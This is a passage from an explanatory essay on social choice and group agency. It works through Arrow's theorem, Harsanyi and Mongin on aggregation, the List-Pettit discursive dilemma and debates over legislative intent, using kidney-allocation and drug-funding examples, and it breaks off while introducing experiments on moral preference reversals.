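A standard proof uses the rankings of the three kidney blocs. A group of members is decisive if the parliament follows it whenever its members agree. By weak Pareto, the whole parliament is decisive. Any decisive group with more than one member can be split in two. Suppose the first part has the ranking of bloc 1, the second part has the ranking of bloc 2, and everyone else has the ranking of bloc 3. Both parts rank L above S, so the parliament does too. If the parliament also ranks L above W, it sides with the second part alone, because everyone else ranks W above L. If it doesn't, then it ranks W at least as high as L, and L above S, so it must rank W above S. It then sides with the first part alone, because everyone else ranks S above W. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed against everyone else on one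 pair of options, and the other conditions imply that this group prevails on every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves one member, who is a dictator.

To escape Arrow's theorem, a parliament has to give up one of its conditions. If it gives up social ordering, it can keep majority rule and accept the cycles. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a standard for individual choice to collective choice, where it might not belong. Arrow answered that without a transitive ranking, the decision depends on the path that leads to it, such as the speaker's order of votes. A parliament could also weaken the condition by requiring "better than" to be transitive but not "equally good". Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules this adds are ones in which every member of some group has a veto. The parliament ranks one option above another whenever the whole group does,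 and never when anyone in the group strictly prefers the other. If every member of parliament belongs to the group, the kidney blocs leave all three policies tied.

Without weak Pareto, the parliament could rank W above L even when every member ranks L above W. Arrow thought that only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could support this. Sen was less sure, because he had shown that weak Pareto can conflict with letting each person decide their own private affairs. A dictator would provide a ranking, and perhaps a utility function, but these would represent the dictator's moral preferences rather than the parliament's.

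Independence of irrelevant alternatives looks like the easiest condition to drop, but without it the parliament's preference between two policies can depend on how members rank a third. Under the Borda count, each bloc gives two points to its best policy, one to the next and none to its worst. In the cycle every policy gets three points, so all three tie. Now suppose bloc 2 moves S to the bottom, making its ranking L, W, S. W then gets four points, L three and S two. The parliament has come to prefer W to L, although nobody has changed their mind about those two policies. Members also have a reason to lie. If L, W, S is bloc 2's honest ranking, W wins when the bloc votes honestly, but L ties for first place if the bloc moves W to the bottom.

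### Options on a line, and options on a plane

A parliament may not need the remaining condition, unrestricted domain. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Preferences about how much to spend on transplants might well be single-peaked. Black showed that, with an odd number of members who have such preferences, majority rule always produces a complete and transitive ranking. The median member's favourite, which has as many members' favourites on one side as on the other, ranks first.

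With three policies, preferences are single-peaked if there is a policy that nobody ranks last, which then goes in the middle of the line. In the cycle each policy is some bloc's worst, so no ordering of the three makes the preferences single-peaked, as Morreau (2014) leaves readers to check in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. If bloc 3 comes to think that L is second best and W worst, L is no longer any bloc's worst policy. Majorities then prefer L to S, S to W and L to W, which gives the parliament a ranking. Some political theorists hope that debate has this effect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from 2013 that it sometimes does.

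It is harder for debate to succeed when members disagree about several things at once, as they usually do about morality. Suppose a bill sets how many priority points patients get for a long wait and how many for urgent need. Bloc 1 thinks the right numbers are 100 and 100, bloc 2 prefers 140 and 100, and bloc 3 prefers 100 and 140. Between any two bills, each bloc prefers the one closer to its ideal in straight-line distance on a graph. The current law sets both numbers at 110. The speaker proposes four bills in turn, each against the law as it stands at that point.

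| Points for waiting and urgency | Distance from bloc 1's ideal | From bloc 2's | From bloc 3's | Blocs in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110 (old law) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | |
| 129, 129 | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 2 and 3 |
| 129, 72 | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | 1 and 2 |
| 72, 72 | 39.6 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 1 and 3 |
| 167, 167 | 94.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 2 and 3 |

Every bill passes, and all three blocs end up much further from their ideals than under the old law. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if members prefer bills closer to their ideals and every bill loses to some other bill, a speaker can get from any bill to any other through a series of majority votes. In two dimensions, an unbeaten bill exists only when the members' ideals are arranged in a balanced way around it.

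To steer votes as McKelvey describes, a speaker must know every member's ideal law and control the agenda, and members must vote on each bill without looking ahead. Few speakers are in that position. Still, a series of majority votes is poor evidence that a parliament prefers the law it ends with to the law it started with.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

All of these results use rankings alone. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Harsanyi disagreed, and the 1955 paper in which he separated ethical from subjective preferences also contains a much more encouraging theorem. Suppose that each member satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the parliament satisfies them too, and that the parliament finds two lotteries equally good whenever all its members do. Then the parliament's utility function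 is a weighted sum of the members' functions:

$$U(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the parliament also prefers an option whenever some member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, we can choose weights that are all positive.

The rough argument starts from the unanimity condition, which means that the parliament's expected utility for a lottery can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries at even odds puts each member's expected utility halfway between its two original values, and it must do the same to the parliament's. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, does this for every mixture.

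Suppose the three blocs keep their rankings from the cycle, and their attitudes to gambles give these utilities:

| Policy | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Equally weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| L | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| S | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The parliament now ranks L above S and S above W, so the cycle is gone, but this ranking is easily changed. If bloc 3's weight rises from 1 to 1.2, S scores 1.7 and overtakes L. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so 10, 6 and 0 would represent bloc 1's preferences just as well. Adding those numbers to the other blocs' utilities puts W far ahead, with 10.2.

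The theorem is true whatever units we use, because a smaller weight can make up for a larger unit. But "equal weights" means nothing until somebody decides how the members' units compare. One convention gives every member a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. This treats a member who is nearly indifferent between the policies the same as a member who thinks one of them is an outrage. So a parliament that follows Harsanyi needs a moral judgement about how much each member's concerns count, and its members may disagree about that as well. They may also deny that the parliament should satisfy independence, for the reason Diamond's coin toss illustrates.

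### Unanimity for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose bloc 3 has left the parliament and the other two blocs are considering a bill on organ donation. Bloc 1 wants donations to rise, and thinks the bill will raise them with probability 0.9. Bloc 2 objects to taking organs from the dead. It wants donations to fall, and thinks they will fall with probability 0.9. Each bloc's utility is +1 if it gets the outcome it wants and −1 if it gets the other one, so each expects

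$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = +0.8$$

from the bill, and everybody votes for it. But if donations rise, the equally weighted sum of the two utilities is $1 - 1 = 0$, and if they fall it is $-1 + 1 = 0$. The sum is zero whatever happens. If the bill also has any small cost, the parliament's utility function will reject a bill that every member favours.

Better forecasts can't help, because the total is the same whether donations rise or fall. The parliament could favour the bill by giving bloc 1 more weight and adopting bloc 1's forecast, but this won't work for every bill. Suppose the stakes are higher, so that each bloc gains 1 if its forecast is right and loses 8 if it is wrong. Each bloc still expects a small gain, since $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$. But the equally weighted total is now −7 whether donations rise or fall, and a weighted total can be positive in one of those cases only if one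 bloc counts for more than eight times as much as the other.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a general result of this kind. He assumed that the members and the body all satisfy the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which an agent's preferences reveal its probabilities as well as its utilities. If the body must also respect unanimous strict preferences, then under some technical conditions it must adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If it must respect unanimity in the stronger sense, which also covers cases where some members are indifferent, there is no solution. The technical conditions ensure that the members' views are different enough, and Mongin found that other solutions may exist without them. Some writers have responded by giving up unanimity, and others by no longer requiring the body to maximise expected utility.

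Mongin himself thought unanimity was at fault. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he had written in 1997, he imagines a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between them. Some of the poor country's inhabitants want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience without changing a way of life they value. Mongin argues that this agreement gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge. He thinks a bare preference isn't a reason, so the organisation has to look at the inhabitants' reasons, which contradict each other.

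A natural repair is to respect unanimity only when the members agree about both the probabilities and the values of the outcomes. Mongin shows that this restriction avoids his impossibility theorem, but he doesn't think it is enough. He describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Someone who draws a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, so the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. If both people report this opinion to an observer, she can infer that both drew white, which makes the number even, so she should reject the judgement they share. The difficulty disappears once they hear each other's reports, so a parliament that debates before it votes is in a better position than one that only collects opinions.

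The bridge argument is a convincing objection to treating unanimous votes as the moral preference of the whole body, but a less convincing reason for a parliament to defeat the donation bill. Mongin notes that a vote can make a decision legitimate because it comes from the people, whatever their reasons. The donation bill may therefore be a legitimate law even if the parliament, as distinct from its members, has no aim in passing it.

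### Weights that shift as evidence arrives

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, takes the opposite course and keeps unanimity. He considers two players, who could be two countries or a couple with a household robot, and who agree on how a machine should act for them. They have different values and different beliefs. An agreement is Pareto optimal if no other agreement would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, with each player judging by their own beliefs. Critch proves that, in every such agreement, after the machine has made observations $o$, it chooses its next action to maximise

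$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o] \;+\; w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o].$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the starting weights, $P_1(o)$ is the probability player 1 assigned to those observations given the machine's past actions, and $E_1[U_1 \mid o]$ is player 1's expected utility given those observations. The machine uses each player's own beliefs to judge what is good for that player, and over time it gives more weight to the player who predicted the observations better. If the players have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

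For the donation bill, this means the two blocs could start with equal weights and agree to pass it. Bloc 1 gives a rise in donations a probability of 0.9, and bloc 2 gives it 0.1, so if donations rise, bloc 1's values will count nine times as much as bloc 2's in later decisions. If donations fall, bloc 2 gets the same advantage. Both blocs can accept this in advance because each expects to gain the greater weight.

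Critch shows how much this can matter with the example of a robot dividing a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, compared with 20 from an even split. No robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed-weight sum of their utilities can do as well for both.

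The machine has a single utility function, but only over a strange set of possibilities. Critch gets his result by treating the machine as uncertain between two worlds, one where events follow Alice's beliefs and her values are correct, and another where the same is true of Bob. When the machine sees the colour of a cake, it learns whose values are correct. Critch calls this connection between facts and values a fiction. The connection also explains why his result doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem. The value of giving Alice the cake now depends on the colour the machine saw, and Savage's axioms don't allow the value of an outcome to depend on the state of the world in this way.

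The arrangement makes good sense as a bargain, but it is an odd account of what a parliament thinks is right, since a good forecast about organ donations isn't evidence that donations are good. It also depends on the strong assumption that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and Critch points out that they may have reasons to misreport both their beliefs and their values. Pareto optimality doesn't determine the starting weights either, because a machine that gives one player no weight can also be Pareto optimal.

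### Unanimity rule as a preference

A parliament could avoid weights by changing a policy only when nobody objects. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) argues that such a body has consistent preferences without having a utility function in the ordinary sense. Its example is a committee of two choosing a pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, so they will exchange a plain pizza for either topping but never one topping for the other. The committee's preferences contain no cycles, so nobody can take its money through a series of trades that leaves it with the pizza it started with. But its preferences are incomplete, so it keeps whichever topping it has.

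Wentworth also notes that the reverse holds. If there are finitely many options, any ranking without cycles, however many gaps it has, can be represented by some committee whose members each have a veto. Such a committee resembles the set of utility functions that can represent one person's incomplete ranking, with one member for each function, although Wentworth leaves gambles aside. The members of the imagined committee needn't match the real ones. The three kidney blocs don't all agree on the order of any two policies, so if each has a veto, the current law stays in force. But two members with opposite rankings, W, L, S and S, L, W, would produce the same deadlock, so we can't tell from the parliament's preferences how many blocs it contains.

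Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and a co-author withdrew part of the argument because they had come to think that members with vetoes can do better by making a deal. In a kidney version of their example, only blocs 1 and 3 have vetoes, and chances to change the law come up at random. Both blocs prefer W to L. But bloc 1 won't let S replace L, and bloc 3 won't let W replace S, so the parliament may be stuck with L for a long time before a chance comes up to move straight to W. Suppose bloc 1 agrees to let S replace L with some probability, and in return bloc 3 agrees to let W replace S with some probability. They choose the two probabilities so that S is in force exactly as often as before. The parliament then spends less time under L and more under W, as both blocs prefer. Wentworth and his co-author argue that members will keep making such deals until the body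 has a utility function.

Coalition agreements between parties work in much the same way, so the argument is somewhat plausible for parliaments. But the members must be able to bind themselves, and they must expect the same opportunities to arise, or they may not find probabilities that suit them all. The two men also present their argument as a sketch for somebody else to make rigorous. The argument fits moral vetoes less well than disputes about pizza. A bloc that vetoes a policy because it believes the policy breaks an absolute duty may refuse to lift its veto at any probability, however good the rest of the deal.

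Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, get a utility function out of unanimity rule without any deals. They study organisations that accept or reject projects, and they assume that people judge with some random error. A member whose utility for a project is $u$ approves it with probability $1/(1+e^{-u})$. They combine the members' probabilities according to the organisation's rule, and then ask what utility would make one person approve just as often. Two members with a utility of 0 each approve half the time. Under unanimity the organisation approves a quarter of the time, as would a single person with a utility of about −1.1. In general,

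$$u_{\text{unanimity}} = -\log\left(e^{-u_A} + e^{-u_B} + e^{-(u_A+u_B)}\right),$$

which is close to the smallest of $u_A$, $u_B$ and $u_A + u_B$. If one member's approval is enough, the organisation's utility is close to the largest of the three.

The method applies even when members want opposite things. In one of Csaszar and Eklund's examples, half of a university department likes theoretical researchers and the other half likes empirical ones. Under unanimity, the department acts as if it wanted candidates in the middle, but it approves even the most appealing of them only about 20% of the time. Csaszar and Eklund don't think Arrow's theorem is an obstacle, because they describe what an actual rule does rather than seek one that meets his conditions. They leave majority voting to later work. Their numbers measure how readily an organisation accepts each project on its own, so a parliament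 might have a higher number for W than for L and still be unable to agree on replacing L with W.

These utility functions can differ from the members' own. Suppose a project pays $x$, one member's utility is $5 + x$ and the other's is $-5 + 3x$. Both functions are straight lines, so each member finds an even chance of +10 or −10 as good as a certain 0. If both members must approve, the organisation finds the gamble as bad as a certain loss of 2.5. If one approval is enough, it finds the gamble as good as a certain gain of 4.4. Under either rule, the organisation breaks the unanimity condition in Harsanyi's theorem, because both members are indifferent between the gamble and 0 but the organisation is not. Its utility function therefore need not be a weighted sum of theirs.

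## Majority judgements and the claim that a body can have a mind of its own

Public bodies vote on reasons as well as on policies. Suppose a three-member committee in a health ministry decides whether to pay for a new drug for kidney patients. Its rules require it to fund the drug if the drug prolongs life enough and the cost is acceptable, and to refuse otherwise.

| Member | Prolongs life enough? | Cost acceptable? | Fund it? |
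|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every member has applied the rules correctly. But the committee agrees that the drug works well enough and that the cost is acceptable, yet refuses to pay. A different majority supports each premise, and only member 1 belongs to both.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, retell one of their cases. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour broke it. Three judges vote in the same pattern as the committee. The defendant wins by two to one if the court counts their votes on liability, but loses if it counts their votes on the contract and on the breach and then applies the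 law. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The same problem arises when the conditions are joined by "or" instead of "and". Suppose the law grants a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three therefore want a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

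The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that any group that gives reasons can face this problem, which he renamed the discursive dilemma. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003), he imagines the worker-owners of a company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different claim, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each claim has a majority of two to one.

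Groups that never vote on their reasons can still run into the dilemma over time. In another of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. Two of the three members oppose new taxes. One of them would cut other spending to pay for defence, and the other would cut defence to pay for the rest. The third member would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget adds up, but majority votes commit the party to spending more on everything without raising taxes.

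### The List-Pettit theorem

Christian List and Pettit proved that many other ways of counting votes have the same defect. Their theorem concerns a body of two or more people who judge two unconnected propositions, $P$ and $Q$, as well as "$P$ and $Q$" and its negation. They assume that each member's judgements have three properties. They are complete, which here means that the member accepts either each proposition or its negation. They are consistent, so the member never accepts both. And they are deductively closed, so the member accepts whatever follows from the other judgements. The procedure for combining them must meet three conditions:

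- Universal domain: it works for every combination of judgements that such members could have.
- Anonymity: it gives the same result if members swap their judgements with one another.
- Systematicity: the body's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and the same pattern of acceptance leads to the same verdict on every proposition.

No procedure that meets these conditions always produces collective judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

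The drug committee shows why. Let $P$ be "the drug prolongs life enough" and $Q$ be "the cost is acceptable". Two members accept $P$, two accept $Q$, and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the committee must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, $P$ and $Q$ together contradict "not both". If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "$P$ and $Q$", which implies $P$, a proposition it did not accept. For larger committees with an odd number of members, we can keep the three numbers equal by adding pairs in which one person accepts both premises and the other rejects both. With an even number, members can split equally between "both" and "not both", so the committee must accept both propositions or neither.

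The committee prefers refusing the drug to funding it by two votes to one. That ranking is coherent, but the committee lacks a consistent set of reasons for it. A majority cycle is a different problem, and it can't arise here because it needs at least three options and the committee has only two.

List and Pettit (2004) compared their theorem with results about preferences in a companion paper, also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Their conditions are more demanding than the matching ones in Arrow's theorem. Anonymity requires every member to count equally, which is stronger than Arrow's ban on dictators. Systematicity requires the same rule for every proposition, while Arrow's independence condition lets a body use different rules for different pairs of options. A body willing to treat some propositions differently from others can therefore escape the List-Pettit theorem more easily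 than Arrow's.

### What the committee can do

The committee's record depends on which procedure it adopts.

| Procedure | Prolongs life enough? | Cost acceptable? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based vote | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based vote | no verdict | no verdict | no |
| Keep the conclusion, reverse the verdict on cost | yes | no | no |
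| Keep the conclusion, reverse the verdict on benefit | no | yes | no |
| Unanimity on every question | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

In a premise-based vote, the committee votes only on the drug's benefit and cost, and the funding decision follows logically from those votes. This gives up systematicity, since the committee doesn't decide about funding the way it decides the other two questions. The result is consistent, but it overrules the majority on the question that matters most to patients. In Pettit's company, the same procedure would impose a pay sacrifice that every worker opposes.

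The members must also agree on which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's conclusion can be another's premise. Member 2, for example, might be more certain that the ministry shouldn't fund this drug than about any particular limit on cost, and might work out the limit from that judgement. Members can also be tempted to lie. If member 2 pretends to think the drug doesn't prolong life enough, the majority for that premise disappears and the committee refuses to fund the drug, as member 2 wants. The official record then contains a medical judgement that most of the committee thinks is false.

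A conclusion-based vote removes this temptation and respects the majority's decision, but leaves the committee unable to explain its refusal to a patient. One of the two opponents thinks the drug does too little and the other thinks it costs too much, and a majority rejects each explanation. The committee could supply a reason by keeping the refusal and reversing its verdict on one of the premises. Pettit notes that legal writers overlooked this possibility, because courts take for granted that the premises come first. But the votes don't determine which premise to reverse, so someone has to choose whether to tell patients that the drug is too weak or that it is too expensive.

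Alternatively, the members could give up anonymity and let the chair decide whenever the votes conflict. List and Pettit compare this to a company whose directors keep its commitments consistent but may face a revolt by the shareholders. The drawback is that the chair's opinion counts for more than the other members'.

Members who talk first may not need any special procedure. List showed that majority voting is safe if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The member in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the body's judgements are exactly that member's. The drug committee can't line up this way, because each of its three members disagrees with both others on one of the three questions and would have to stand at one of the two ends. If member 3 comes to think the cost is too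 high, the order 1, 2, 3 works, and the committee adopts member 2's opinions. List's result resembles Black's result about single-peaked preferences, but it lines up the people instead of the options. It has the same weakness, since nobody can guarantee that discussion will make such a line possible, and List and Pettit cite evidence that discussion can push groups to extremes.

With three questions, the committee could instead require more than two-thirds of its members to support each verdict. Fewer than a third would then reject any given verdict, so at least one member would accept all the verdicts, which means they can't contradict each other. In a parliament of 300, each verdict would need at least 201 votes. The parliament might still accept both premises about a drug and reach no verdict on funding it. List and Pettit think most groups that demanded this much agreement would be unable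 to act. They also consider letting a group keep its contradictions or ignore what its judgements imply, but they think the results would be too irrational to guide anyone.

### From a consistent record to a group agent

Pettit thinks that groups with a purpose usually choose to be consistent, and that this turns them into agents. Such a group has to make judgements about how to pursue its purpose, and eventually its past judgements will determine how it ought to answer some new question, whatever its current members think. If the group contradicts itself, its actions work against each other and outsiders stop believing in its purpose. It can't always drop old commitments to avoid this, because people would stop taking its commitments seriously. So it will often follow its past judgements rather than a current majority. Pettit allows that a group may sometimes live with an inconsistency,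 but not as a general habit.

Many philosophers hold that an agent is something that forms beliefs and intentions, revises them more or less as reason requires, and acts on them. Pettit argues that a group with a consistent record meets this standard and is therefore a group agent, an organised body that forms and acts on attitudes of its own, not merely those of its members. The philosopher Anthony Quinton had denied that group agents exist. He held that when we say the working class is determined to resist a law, we mean that all or most workers are. Pettit's company is a counterexample, at least if it uses a premise-based vote, because when the chair announces that the company will give up the pay rise, no worker yet intends that it should.

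This doesn't require a mysterious group spirit, because the group's attitudes depend entirely on its members' judgements and the procedure they accept. But according to List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, a rational group's judgement on a proposition can't generally be a function of the members' judgements on that proposition alone. Suppose the drug committee uses a premise-based vote and member 3 changes from no-yes-no to no-no-no. Every member's opinion about funding is the same as before, but the committee now refuses the drug instead of funding it. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit add that two groups whose members have identical attitudes can form different attitudes. Given the three members' original judgements, a premise-based committee would fund the drug and a conclusion-based one would refuse it.

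The argument is convincing against Quinton, because a summary of what most members think would wrongly predict what the company will do. It is less secure when members vote strategically. If member 2 lies about the drug's benefit, the best explanation of the committee's refusal is that one member outmanoeuvred the others, and it would be misleading to treat the committee as an agent with beliefs about medicine. So the case for group agency depends partly on how honestly members vote, which no theorem can establish.

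Pettit goes further and calls these groups persons, because we can hold them to what they have said. We can accuse a party of hypocrisy if it adopts a programme of lower taxes and higher spending on everything, but we can't accuse the public of hypocrisy if an opinion poll finds that it wants the same, since each individual may have a consistent view. Pettit admits that such persons are "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". They have no senses or feelings of their own, and they have opinions only on the matters for which their members organised them.

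### Shepsle's objection

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle drew almost the opposite conclusion about legislatures in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992). Judges often interpret an unclear law by asking what the legislature intended. Shepsle thought this was a mistake, because majorities can cycle and which version of a law passes may depend on the order of the votes. He called legislative intent an "internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression" (quoted in Tan 2024, *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*).

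Two years later, Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, described Congress as "a body with no head and 535 bellies". They were replying to three scholars who wanted courts to read a statute as the work of a fictitious decision-maker embodying the compromise behind it. They argued that sometimes there is no compromise. Suppose a clean-air bill needs the votes of two factions. One will vote for it only if it promises unqualified protection of the air, and the other only if it permits some pollution in unspoilt areas. The factions can put both provisions into separate parts of the bill, knowing that they may conflict, and let the courts decide. Jorgensen and Shepsle compared this to choosing a lottery over a certain payment, because each faction would rather risk losing in court than accept a compromise. The factions can also agree to say nothing about the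 issue. Jorgensen and Shepsle thought a single decision-maker could not be incoherent in this way.

Large bills also make a majority's preferences hard to infer, because members usually vote on the whole package and may accept a part they dislike to get one they want. Their votes show that a majority preferred the package to nothing, but not that a majority supported any particular part.

These are good reasons not to infer a coherent set of values from a statute, but they don't show that Congress intends nothing. Jorgensen and Shepsle themselves say that when a coalition deliberately leaves a gap, the gap is what it intended. The two factions share an intention to pass the bill and let judges settle the dispute, even though they have opposite preferences about pollution.

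Shepsle and Pettit therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Both start from the fact that individuals with consistent views can cast votes that are inconsistent when combined. Pettit attributes a mind only to groups that correct such inconsistencies, and a coalition that knowingly enacts two conflicting promises has chosen not to. By his test, Congress would not count as an agent with a view about clean air, although one of its committees or parties might.

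### Replies from legal theory

Many scholars share Shepsle's doubts about legislative intent. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds such doubts among legal realists, pragmatists and followers of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who otherwise disagree about how to read statutes. Flanagan (2025), in *Collective Mental Action*, thinks the dominant view among legal philosophers and political scientists is now that a legislature is a "they, not an it".

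The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron accepts much of this scepticism but does not think it damages the authority of law. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that members of a large and diverse assembly may share little beyond the text they vote on. He thinks citizens should obey that text out of respect for the legislature and its procedures, not out of deference to what the majority that passed it thought. If Waldron is right, a parliament can make binding law about kidneys without having a moral ranking of kidney policies.

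Richard Ekins defends legislative intent in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), arguing that legislators share a standing intention to make law for the common good by adopting proposals through their agreed procedure. When a bill passes, the plan it sets out becomes the legislature's plan, even for those who voted against it. This explains how a divided parliament can act as one body, since the losing side also intends the vote to settle the matter. But the clean-air bill is a difficult case for Ekins, because the two factions adopted a text that contains no single plan.

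Other defenders ask for less agreement. Tan thinks the legislature can intend whatever a large enough share of its members intend. His example is an Australian immigration law that was presented as an exhaustive statement of what a fair hearing required. After a court found that it was not exhaustive, the minister proposed an amendment, explaining that its purpose was to apply the law's fairness requirements to all visa applicants. A majority passed it, so on Tan's view parliament had that purpose. Many members presumably never studied the amendment, but Tan thinks they can form intentions by relying on their party's experts. Another objection is that a group doesn't automatically share its majority's attitude, since most lecturers in a law school may prefer black to other colours without the school itself preferring it. Tan replies that even loosely organised crowds can have intentions,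 as when a spontaneous protest communicates a message.

Collins and Tan offer an alternative closer to Pettit's view. They argue that a legislature has its own "rational point of view", which is shaped by its procedures and structures and not determined by a shared intention or a count of individual intentions. A review in the online journal Jotwell supports them by noting that people attribute goals to universities and corporations without checking whether every member shares them. The comparison is limited, because a corporation usually has officers with authority to decide what it will do and to keep its decisions consistent, while a legislature may have nobody in that role.

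Flanagan proposes that a legislature has a will instead of an intention. He builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who based a legislature's agency on its members' shared preferences about procedure. Flanagan thinks Bratman's account still requires too much coherence and gives individual members of the minority a veto. He requires only that a majority support the procedure, and he allows the legislature to enact laws that don't fit together. Real parliaments probably meet this standard. But the less coherence a theory requires, the less we can learn from it about whether a parliament has a ranking. An intention or an act of will commits a body to one course of action, whereas a utility function has to compare all the available options. A parliament can intend to adopt W, the policy of serving the longest-waiting patient first, without having settled how L and S compare.

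### A group agent's ranking of kidney policies

Pettit's theory allows a parliament to acquire a ranking. Among the three kidney blocs, majorities prefer W to L, L to S, and S to W. Suppose the parliament votes first that W is better than L, and later that L is better than S. If it insists on a consistent record, it must conclude that W is better than S, although two of the blocs think the reverse. Its ranking is now W, L, S, which is complete and transitive, so a utility function can represent it. But if it had voted first on L and S, and then on S and W, its ranking would have been L, S, W, so whoever decides the order of votes still influences the ranking.

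The numbers in such a function would show only how the policies rank. Pettit says group agents make on-or-off judgements and don't have degrees of belief or desire in the ordinary way. To have an expected utility function, the parliament would also need consistent judgements about gambles, such as whether W is better than an even chance of L or S.

The ranking may still not be a moral one, because a body can follow an official ranking without any view about which options are right. The drug committee may fund whatever passes the ministry's two tests, just as a clerk may apply a rule she thinks is unjust. The committee's ranking looks more like a moral preference if the committee treats the tests as answers to a moral question. For example, it might find that its limit on cost excludes nearly all patients with rare diseases, and change the limit because it judges this unfair by its own stated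 principles. A functionalist could then say that the committee has a moral preference, because a judgement about fairness guides what it does. Someone who thinks moral judgement requires feelings or a conscience would still call the ranking a policy.

Even the functionalist has to accept the odd consequence that, if the ministry added a third test, a committee with a premise-based procedure could judge it right to fund a drug when every member thinks it wrong. Pettit's company can likewise accept a sacrifice that every worker opposes. Pettit limits the practical importance of such cases. He thinks it is always up to the individual to decide whether to act for the group or on her own values, so a committee member still has to decide whether to carry out the committee's ranking.

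A group agent's ranking can outlast the people who made it. Suppose an election gives a majority to bloc 3, whose own ranking is S, W, L. If the new members regard the January and June votes as their parliament's commitments, the official ranking is still W, L, S. They can change it to their own by keeping the January vote and judging that S is better than W, which means openly reversing the June vote, much as a person changes her mind. But if a parliament's preference is only what most of its members prefer, the old ranking disappeared on election day and only the laws remain. According to *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation*, theories that define a parliament's preference this way may explain why a statute passed, but they generally can't make sense of it as the action of a single agent. Pettit's theory also has trouble doing so if every election brings another reversal, because he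 thinks nobody can take seriously a group that routinely abandons its commitments.

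## Experiments on how consistent people's moral judgements are

The theorems about parliaments assume that each member has one ranking, but a member can contradict herself too. Psychologists have looked for such contradictions by asking people the same moral question in different ways or on different days. They have also checked whether a long series of answers could come from a single ranking.

### Choosing, rating and matching

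Suppose a health ministry can fund one of two programmes for the same cancer. Programme A saves 50% of patients but leaves them with painful mouth sores during treatment. Programme B saves 45% and prevents the sores. An official could choose the more ethical programme, or she could rate each one on a scale. Psychologists also use a method called matching, in which a colleague hides A's survival rate and the official states the rate that would make A as ethical to fund as B. If she answers 47%, she implies that A is better, because A actually saves 50%. If she answers 60%, she implies that B is better.

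An official with a settled ranking of two programmes, A and B, should rank them the same way whichever method she uses, because the programmes themselves don't change. If she ranks A above B by one method and B above A by another, she shows a preference reversal.

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, looked for reversals with nine pairs of programmes like these. They invented a cancer called Celestroma. In each pair, one programme saved more patients while the other relieved a symptom such as depression, eczema or abdominal pain. Their abstract gives 500 participants, though the final samples in the text add up to 413.

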